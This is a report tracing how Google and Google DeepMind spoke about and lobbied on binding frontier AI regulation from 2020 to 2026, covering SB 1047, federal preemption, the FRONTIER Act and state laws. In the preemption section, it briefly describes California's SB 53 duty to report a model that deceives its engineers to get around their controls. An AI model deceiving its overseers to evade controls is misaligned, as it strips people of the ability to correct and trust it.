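# Google and Google DeepMind on binding regulation of frontier AI

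## 2020 to 2023: Google's leaders call for regulation

Google is one of the largest developers of artificial intelligence. Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds the company's frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws and proposals usually define these by cost, benchmark scores, or training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Since 2020 the leaders of both Google and Google DeepMind have said that governments should regulate AI. Google has also opposed some of the laws that legislators then proposed, including California's SB 1047 in 2024, and has asked for a federal law that would override state ones. Whether these positions conflict depends on what kind of regulation the leaders had in mind, and in the first years they said rather little about that.

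### Who speaks for Google

Sundar Pichai, who has run Google since 2015 and its parent, Alphabet, since December 2019, speaks for the whole company. Demis Hassabis speaks for Google DeepMind. He co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. Letters to legislators and filings to agencies mostly come from the public policy staff under Kent Walker, whom Lawfare introduces as President of Global Affairs at Google and Alphabet.

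DeepMind used to file its own comments. In September 2021 it answered questions about AI risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, and added a footnote that it wrote for itself and "not on behalf of Google". After the merger, the distinction between the two became less clear. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US telecommunications agency, cites the company's main filing of 2023 as a comment from Google DeepMind. Hassabis still gives his own opinions in interviews, and these need to be treated separately. Walker's staff are usually asking a legislature for something, but Hassabis is not when he describes an institution the world may need one day.

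### From a promise to a licence

A voluntary commitment, a weak form of what people call regulation, is a public promise that no authority can enforce as law. Binding regulation means rules that a company must follow by law, with an authority to enforce them and a penalty for breach. Its lightest form for frontier models is the transparency law, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but lets them release a model without anyone's approval. The framework sets out how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find one. Mandatory pre-release testing goes further by requiring someone other than the developer to examine the model for dangerous capabilities before the public can use it. Under licensing, the developer needs an authority's permission to release the model, or in some versions even to train it, and the authority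 can later withdraw that permission.

The order is only rough. A testing requirement with no consequence for a bad result could bind a company less than a transparency law with heavy fines. So it helps to put the same five questions to every position:

1. What must the developer do?
2. Which developers or models does the duty cover?
3. Does it apply before release or after?
4. Who enforces it?
5. What is the penalty?

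It is quite possible to favour "regulation" and leave all five open.

### Pichai's phrase

Pichai's best-known statement on regulating AI comes from an op-ed in the *Financial Times* dated 19 January 2020, a few weeks after he took over Alphabet. In *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, Pichai (2020) wrote that AI "needs to be regulated", adding, "It is too important not to." The next day in Brussels, he called for coordinated American and European rules, as Drozdiak (2020) reported in *A.I. needs to be regulated*. The European Commission published its first white paper on AI about a month later.

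In his January 2020 op-ed, Pichai mostly described the qualities he wanted in AI rules. He wanted them to address safety, explainability, fairness and accountability, balance potential harms against social benefits, and give broad guidance that each sector could adapt. He thought existing frameworks were a good start for medical devices such as AI-assisted heart monitors, but said governments would have to write new rules for self-driving cars. Most concretely, he praised the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, as a "strong foundation". Under that law, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and the French authority had fined Google €50 million a year earlier. But Pichai did not say that AI rules should carry similar penalties, and he proposed no duty for developers of general-purpose models. Hardly anyone was asking for such a duty at the time,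 almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

Google's policy paper *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI* (2020) repeated that AI was too important not to regulate. It argued that regulators should focus on applications and their results, since regulating "the underlying computer science" too early could deprive society of many of the benefits. It recommended that governments turn first to existing sector regulators, and that regulators compare an AI system with the human process it replaces rather than with perfection. It also suggested "self- and co-regulatory frameworks", in which industry writes some or all of the rules, "potentially including some degree of government oversight".

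This position is coherent, but if the law applies only to applications, a health regulator examines the diagnostic tool and nobody in particular examines the general model underneath it. Google's tone also varied with its audience. In a letter to the White House budget office on 12 March 2020, less than two months after the op-ed, Google (2020) agreed that federal agencies must avoid "unnecessary barriers to AI development and use". DeepMind was no more eager for binding rules at this stage. In its 2022 comments on NIST's draft guide to managing AI risk, *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft*, DeepMind supported "flexible and voluntary AI standards".

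By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had brought general-purpose models to public attention. In late March, an open letter signed by Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Pichai responded on the *Hard Fork* podcast on 31 March, as reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023). When asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he asked what that would achieve if others carried on. He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

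That is a reasonable objection to a pause by one company, but on its face it is also an argument for binding rules, because if each laboratory would stop only when its rivals did, someone has to be able to make them all stop. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not quickly agree on one. Pichai did not take up that proposal. He called the spirit of the letter good, said people should take their time thinking about these things, and added that AI was "too important an area not to regulate" and "also too important an area not to regulate well".

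The line already included the word "well" in March, but the better-known version came in Pichai's second *Financial Times* op-ed, on 22 May 2023, where he wrote that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". Today in the Markets' *Google CEO* reprints the op-ed. Pichai was returning to Europe that week, as the European Parliament prepared to vote on its version of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. He asked for discussion among governments, industry, publishers, academics and civil society, and for the US and Europe to build "robust, pro-innovation frameworks" together. He wrote that legislators might not need to start from scratch because existing regulations already offered useful frameworks, but he did not say which ones. The 2023 op-ed is vaguer about this than the 2020 one, although the technology had become much more powerful and Pichai called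 the moment an inflection point.

OpenAI's leaders published a proposal on the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment (Prakash, 2023). The proposal concerned systems that did not exist yet, but it did at least specify what an authority would do and to whom.

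Google's policy agenda, a longer paper that Walker's staff released that May, was no more specific about enforcement. According to Search Engine Journal, it called for a mix of government laws, corporate self-regulation and input from non-governmental organisations. The journal's writer read the paper as asking governments to "get out of the way and get behind AI".

### The comment to NTIA

Google gave its clearest answer of the period in a comment to NTIA on 12 June 2023. NTIA had asked the public in April how the US could hold the makers and users of AI systems accountable, and it received more than 1,440 comments. Google supported "a hub-and-spoke approach", with a central agency like NIST "informing sectoral regulators overseeing AI implementation", and did not want a "Department of AI". Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) quotes the passage, and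 Goodman summarises it in much the same terms.

Under this scheme, the Food and Drug Administration would continue to judge medical software and bank regulators would continue to judge lending models, while NIST gave them common standards and technical advice. Google argued that AI raises different problems in finance and in health care, and that regulators who know those fields would handle them better than a new agency issuing "upstream rules that are not adaptable to the diverse contexts" of use. The important word is probably "upstream", which refers to rules on the model itself, before anyone has built a product on it. Most proposals for regulating frontier models involve such rules.

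OpenAI, by contrast, wanted a new agency that would license the technology. Microsoft also favoured licences for the most capable models, and Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. But Goodman also lists OpenAI among the commenters who thought voluntary commitments were enough for matters such as testing before deployment. Walker took a softer line than his staff did in writing, telling the *Washington Post* that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models, but that the government should look at the technology "more holistically".

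Google's preference had independent support. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington and a critic of the industry, objected to an "FDA for AI" on similar grounds. She wanted certification before deployment, but thought it should depend on what a system is for, and that existing agencies should assert the jurisdiction they have. Sector regulators also already have working enforcement powers, which a new agency would need years to acquire, and some can keep a product off the market.

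The weak point is NIST, the hub, which writes standards but has no power to make anyone follow them. Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* raised this objection at the time. Enforcement therefore depends on the spokes, the sector regulators, and there may not be one for frontier models. A chatbot that helps someone write malicious software, for example, is neither a medical device nor a loan. Goodman's report for NTIA similarly found that general-purpose models present risks that cut across sectors, and that not every sector regulator has the expertise to deal with them. It went beyond Google's proposal by recommending that federal agencies be able to require independent evaluation of high-risk models and systems, in some cases before release.

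Google had answered the fourth of the five questions by saying that existing sector regulators would enforce the rules. The other answers follow from sector law for a bank or a hospital, but mostly don't for the developer of a frontier model.

### Hassabis and the White House commitments

Hassabis talked about larger dangers than Pichai did. On 30 May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it too. The statement was short so that people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it, and it proposed none. Hassabis's signature is therefore good evidence that he took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show which law he would accept.

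In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Demis Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change and could not afford to respond as slowly. He suggested starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science but cannot impose rules. Later there might be an equivalent for AI safety of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency that would audit systems. Only the last of these resembles binding regulation, and he put it furthest off. The atomic agency inspects under treaties that states have signed and cannot itself punish a company, so even a close copy for AI would need national laws to support it. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), published the same week, spoke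 of working together on "guardrails" for the next generation of models.

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Walker attended for Google. The companies said they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, for risks that included biological weapons and cyberattacks. They would also share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Finally, they would publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Most of these commitments applied only to future models more powerful than any then on the market.

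The commitments were more specific than anything in Pichai's op-eds. They set out what developers should do and for which models, and they called for testing before release. But the companies chose their own testers, no authority could enforce the commitments as law, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The commitments were to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden introduced a small part of such regulation on 30 October, when he signed an executive order requiring developers of certain very capable models to make disclosures to the federal government.

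### Whether the early calls meant anything

Some journalists were sceptical from the first op-ed. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) said technology executives had taken to embracing regulation "as long as the rules are written on their terms." TNW's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) said the piece looked like a "preemptive strike". Pichai had named "nefarious uses of facial recognition" as a real concern, and Google did not sell the technology while Amazon and others did. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says there is 'no question'* (2020) asked why Google, if it thought facial recognition a danger to the public, did not call for a law on that specific issue.

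A company can want regulation and still care how legislators write it. Google made roughly this case in June 2024 in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, where it asked regulators to focus on specific outputs rather than try to manage fast-moving computer science. Google staff had asked for much the same in 2020. The Center for AI Policy supported three of the seven principles but called the list "something of a mixed bag" in its *Statement on Google's AI Principles* (2024).

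Critics say Google's calls for regulation would fit almost any law. That is about right for Pichai's op-eds but too strong for the NTIA comment, which is hard to reconcile with a central licensing agency. Pichai could have answered his critics by naming one duty and one penalty he would accept for Google's own models, but neither op-ed does this.

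## 2024: Google opposes California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill specified which models it covered, what their developers had to do and when, who would enforce the rules, and the penalties for breaking them. Google, one of the few companies likely to fall under the bill, opposed it.

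### What the bill required

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions of the bill between March and August. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes roughly the version that the large developers were writing to legislators about.

At that point the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. The most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of that computing power, so the duties would have fallen on the next generation. A developer who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result. The March version was broader because it had no cost threshold and also covered smaller models that could be expected to perform as well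 as those above the computing threshold, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting on its own, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious or violent felony.

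Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely, including every copy under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol and send it to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, identify the tests that would show this, and describe when the developer would shut the model down.

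Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. From 2028, the developer would also need a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

After release, the developer had to certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours. It could not stop employees from taking concerns about compliance to the state attorney general, or retaliate against those who did. Companies that rent out large computing clusters, as Google does, had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

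The attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. Courts could also award damages to people harmed, or order the developer to shut down or delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

SB 1047 fell somewhere between transparency laws and licensing. Developers would test their own models and would not need official approval to release them. Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, contrasts this approach with the licensing that Sam Altman had recommended to the US Senate a year earlier.

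### Google's letter

Google's letter to legislators about SB 1047 is known only from press reports, which quote a single sentence. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (12 August 2024), Google claimed the bill would make "California one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment." The article calls the letter lengthy but doesn't give its date or name its signatory or recipient, and it mentions no amendments Google requested. Given the article's publication date, Google must have been responding to the bill's 3 July text or an earlier version.

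According to a photo caption in LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, a reprint of the same article, Meta and Google said that the bill fundamentally misunderstands the industry, a claim too general to test against the bill's text. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a policy research institute, attributes a more specific argument to Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations together. They objected that the bill regulated how companies develop models rather than the harms from using them, and predicted that this would hamper innovation and make California and the US less competitive. Google made much the same argument to NTIA in 2023 when it opposed "upstream" rules, so its letter on SB 1047 probably made it too.

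The claim about jurisdictions is only partly convincing. In his reply of 11 August to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, Wiener pointed out that the duties applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, so moving a laboratory to Texas would not avoid them. He added that people had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and had been wrong. But Google had complained about deployment as well as development, and Lofgren's letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, had warned that companies might not release models in California. She noted that Meta had recently held back advanced models from Europe.

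The phrase "one of the world's least favorable" is harder to defend. According to the committee's analysis, the EU's AI Act used a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so Google already faced a law elsewhere that covered smaller models. But the two measures imposed different duties, so the threshold alone doesn't show which was more burdensome.

The objection that the bill regulated development is accurate, since several of its duties began before training, but there is disagreement about whether that is a fault. A hospital regulator can act on a diagnostic tool after seeing how doctors use it, but if the harm is a biological weapon, a rule that applies only once a model is misused may come too late. The committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, making this argument about frontier models in general.

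Google does not seem to have opposed every provision. The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little in their letters about the bill's whistleblower protections, and Google declined to comment on them.

### What the August amendments changed

On 15 August Wiener accepted a set of amendments, which Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described as an attempt to make the bill more palatable to the industry. The main changes were these:

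| Subject | June text | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No new division; a nine-member board and the existing Government Operations Agency |
| Who receives the safety protocol | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | No perjury penalty |
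| Outside audit | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Annual audit, from 2026 |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered above a computing threshold | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million |

Some of the amendments moved the bill closer to Google's position. They removed the proposed new division, which was the closest thing in the bill to the "Department of AI" that Google had told NTIA it did not want. They also shifted enforcement towards cases of actual harm or imminent threat, which partly addressed the complaint that the bill punished development rather than harm. But the amendments gave people who objected to upstream rules in principle no reason to change their position, because developers still had to write a protocol before training and assess the model before release, and the bill still selected models by their size and cost rather than their use.

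Google apparently still opposed SB 1047 after it was amended. The Carnegie Endowment's September description of the amended bill listed the company among the opponents. Some critics outside the large companies also remained unconvinced. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities or open-source developers.

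Other laboratories facing the same duties took different positions. In a July letter to Buffy Wicks, a Democratic Assembly member, Anthropic proposed dropping the Frontier Model Division and removing "broad pre-harm enforcement", meaning penalties for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. After the bill was amended, Dario Amodei wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill, stressing its support for federal regulation.

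In its letter, Anthropic named the provisions it wanted changed, and Wiener changed several of them. No report of Google's letter mentions a similar proposal.

### The trade associations

Much of the detailed argument against SB 1047 came from business coalitions, and not all of it should be attributed to Google. The California Chamber of Commerce led the largest coalition. In March, the Chamber's *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter in Opposition to CA SB 1047* (2024) argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. Its *Floor Alert* (2024) of 23 August called for "a national approach" and cited the White House commitments, which many Chamber members had signed. In September, its *Request for Veto* (2024) criticized the bill's "unrealistic guarantees", liability rules, shutdown requirement and checks on cloud customers.

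The chamber also commissioned a poll in which 46% of respondents opposed the bill and 28% supported it. The question included the claim that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, although hardly any startup would have spent $100 million training a model.

Google has a clearer connection to another letter, in which a group that included the trade association Chamber of Progress asked Governor Gavin Newsom on 27 August to veto the bill. The signatories of the letter, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), acknowledged that supporters had adopted amendments in good faith, but said these could not fix the "fundamental problem" that the bill regulated model development. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) names Google as a member of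 Chamber of Progress, alongside Apple, Amazon and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. That report appeared a year after the letter, and a member need not agree with everything its association signs. Still, the letter matches the argument that the Carnegie Endowment attributed to Google and others.

### Whether California should wait for Congress

Fortune (2024) reported in July that opponents wanted to wait for more federal guidance, and supporters answered that the state had already waited too long to regulate social media. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. One of the opponents' better arguments was that technical standards for testing did not exist yet, so developers could not know what would satisfy the law.

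Wiener agreed that the field was still evolving. But he noted that NIST had published a detailed draft in July on managing the misuse of such models, and argued that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never pass anything. He told Lofgren that, apart from the law against TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks", and that California had acted in its place on privacy, social media and net neutrality. He told startup founders, "I don't have any confidence the federal government is going to act". The main federal measure was Biden's 2023 executive order, which the Republican platform promised to repeal. President Trump repealed it in January 2025.

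A single national rule would be simpler for a company that releases the same model everywhere, which is a legitimate reason to prefer one. But in the summer of 2024 Congress was not close to passing one, so stopping the state bill meant leaving the voluntary commitments in place. None of the reports quote Google opposing SB 1047 on the grounds that regulation should be federal, though in 2025 it asked for federal preemption of state AI laws.

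Wiener's other main argument was that the chief executives of Google, Meta and OpenAI had all offered to test their models, and the bill would require them to do so, the NZ Herald reported. Google had made that offer in its 2023 White House commitments, and it made further commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. That same month, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. The bill's supporters wanted to make such promises enforceable because, as Wiener said in hearings, nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressures they would face.

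He overstated the similarity a little. The bill added a legal standard, outside audits and large penalties. A company can sincerely intend to run a test without wanting a court to judge whether the test was adequate. But that would be an objection to liability, whereas the one sentence reporters quoted from Google's letter was about how attractive California is as a place to do business.

### Hassabis and DeepMind's employees

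The Assembly committee cited Demis Hassabis in support of legislation, listing him in its analysis among the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk and describing the need to respond as evident. Neither that analysis nor the press reports of the dispute include any statement by Hassabis about SB 1047, so it is unclear whether he agreed with Google's opposition.

On 9 September, at least 113 current and former staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the year before, also supported it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it.

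### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Google had argued since 2020 that regulators should look at applications, and the governor agreed on this point.

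Newsom's other main reason was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That is an argument for covering more developers. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wanted consequences for bad actors to be "clear and enforceable". The coalitions had asked for a national approach, but Newsom wrote that California "will not abandon its responsibility".

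Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on what should come next. Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity. The following year he introduced SB 53, a transparency bill, which Newsom signed.

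## 2025 to 2026: Google seeks one federal rule and faces new state and European laws

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left California free to try again. Less than six months later, on 13 March 2025, Google asked the federal government to stop states from regulating frontier models. It made the request in a twelve-page submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

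### The March 2025 submission

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) urged the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models", meaning that federal law would override those state laws. Google called this "properly a federal prerogative" and argued that fragmented rules would slow the development of AI. It wanted a "unified national framework" focused on national security instead, but did not say what that framework would require of developers. Most of the relevant passages are about what developers should not have to do.

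Google proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in a system's life should be responsible, and liable, for that step. Because the developer of a model often cannot see how a deployer (a business that builds the model into a product) uses it, the deployer would manage the risks of that use. This is sensible for a bank's lending tool, but Google added, "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* took this to mean that if someone used a future Gemini model to create a new pathogen, Google would not want to be held responsible.

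The two statements are somewhat inconsistent. A developer decides what a model learns and which safeguards it has, so under the test of control, the developer should bear some responsibility when those safeguards fail. A blanket exemption for misuse would matter most for biological weapons and cyberattacks, the harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

Google was more flexible on disclosure. It supported model cards and technical reports, which describe a model's training, performance and limits, and noted that publishing them was already an industry norm. It asked the government to oppose mandates that would expose trade secrets, help competitors copy products or show attackers how to bypass safeguards. Legislators have mostly accepted that concern, and the main federal bill of 2026 lets developers redact their reports for such reasons.

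Google wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create "voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks". Google thought the government should be able to test models in areas where officials have unique expertise, such as weapons and cybersecurity. Under Google's proposal, which it called "test once, run everywhere", other countries would accept the results of the home government's tests. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to take the American test, but no legal duty. In a passage asking the US government to push back against foreign rules, Google also wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models.

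Google proposed no binding federal duty on frontier developers in exchange for preemption. Its closest proposal was that, if governments choose to regulate high-risk systems, developers should give deployers the documentation they need to comply with the law.

### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating an entire subject. How much regulation remains then depends on what Congress enacts in place of the state laws.

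Under California's SB 53, Google must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if one of its models deceives the company's engineers to get around their controls. This applies when the deception happens outside any test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would stop states from imposing their own duties to report such incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Google would still have to report them, but to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and help enforce the duty, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

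If Congress forbids the state rule without replacing it, Google would no longer have a specific duty to tell anyone. It might do so anyway, and general laws, such as those against fraud, would still apply.

For a duty of this kind, then, critics are right that preemption without a federal standard leaves no rule. Google replies that it asked for a national framework along with preemption. That is true, but it specified so little about the framework that a law blocking state rules and funding voluntary tests at NIST would have met most of its requests.

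Even a law with real federal duties can leave a gap before its rules are ready. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which broadly supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

### The moratorium and the executive order

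The first serious attempt at preemption came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing their AI laws for ten years without setting a federal rule in their place. House California Democrats (2025) wrote to Senate leaders on 5 June with "strong objections" to this "sweeping" moratorium. The moratorium went well beyond Google's March request, which concerned frontier models, because it also covered state laws on ordinary uses of AI.

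Google does not seem to have defended the moratorium in public, but there is evidence that it lobbied for it. The *Financial Times* reported on 18 June, citing unnamed sources, that lobbyists for Google, Amazon and other companies were pressing the Senate to adopt the moratorium, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Chip Pickering, who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, was openly lobbying for it on behalf of members that include Google. AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI* says that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to the newspaper.

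Google's own disclosures add little. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed that January, lists H.R. 1, but federal rules do not require companies to disclose which side they took. The bill also changed the tax treatment of research spending, which Google also reported lobbying on. Google probably favoured the moratorium, given what it had asked for in March, but the evidence comes from anonymous sources and a trade association.

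The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that a handful of Republicans had argued the moratorium would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights. In August, Bloomberg Government named Google among those still pushing the White House and Congress to block state regulation. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

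President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, pointed out within days. In the example above, Google would still have to report to California unless a court struck down that requirement.

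Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), which covers federal action up to 29 November 2026, does not report a position from Google on the order. In March 2026 the White House followed the order with a legislative framework, in which it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws where the two conflict, but none of these measures is a statute.

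### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the first of these attempts to pair preemption with substantial duties for frontier developers. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how the models are used.

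In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also included incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

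This draft answered the earlier objection that there would be no rule, but Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling, so that states could not respond to new harms. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but "net-negative as written" because its preemption of state law was so broad.

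Obernolte and Trahan narrowed it in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would bar new state duties on developers in just three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing, and incident reporting. Its heaviest duties would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, a group that almost certainly includes Google. These companies would have to give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to their records and risk assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

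Rep. Lori Trahan's office included his comment in *What They're Saying*, its collection of praise for the bill. The collection quotes no frontier developers, so Google's absence is weak evidence of its position.

*A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which Google published the same month as the discussion draft, is a better guide to the company's view. Google now accepted binding rules for frontier developers, written by an industry-funded body under federal supervision. It also accepted incident reporting, annual independent audits and the publication of safety frameworks. It used milder language about the states than in 2025, saying that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on matters important to national security.

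That change from March 2025 brings Google fairly close to the FRONTIER Act on what a developer must do. They differ more on who may see the results. Google wanted auditors to send their final reports confidentially to the industry body, whereas the bill would require developers to publish a redacted version and send it to the attorneys general. Google's proposals for frontier models also include no penalty.

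The bill was still in committee in September. On 19 November Trahan's office called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. That would address Carson's complaint but would not give Google the single rule it has asked for. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the sponsors are already rewriting the bill to protect stronger state rules.

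### Three state laws

While Congress argued, three states passed laws for frontier developers.

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
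| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical incidents; register with the state; undergo an annual independent audit |

SB 53, Wiener's second attempt after SB 1047, had a much easier passage. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Office of Governor Newsom (2025) presented the law as building on the expert report that Newsom had commissioned. It is a transparency law with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Anthropic and Meta both welcomed it.

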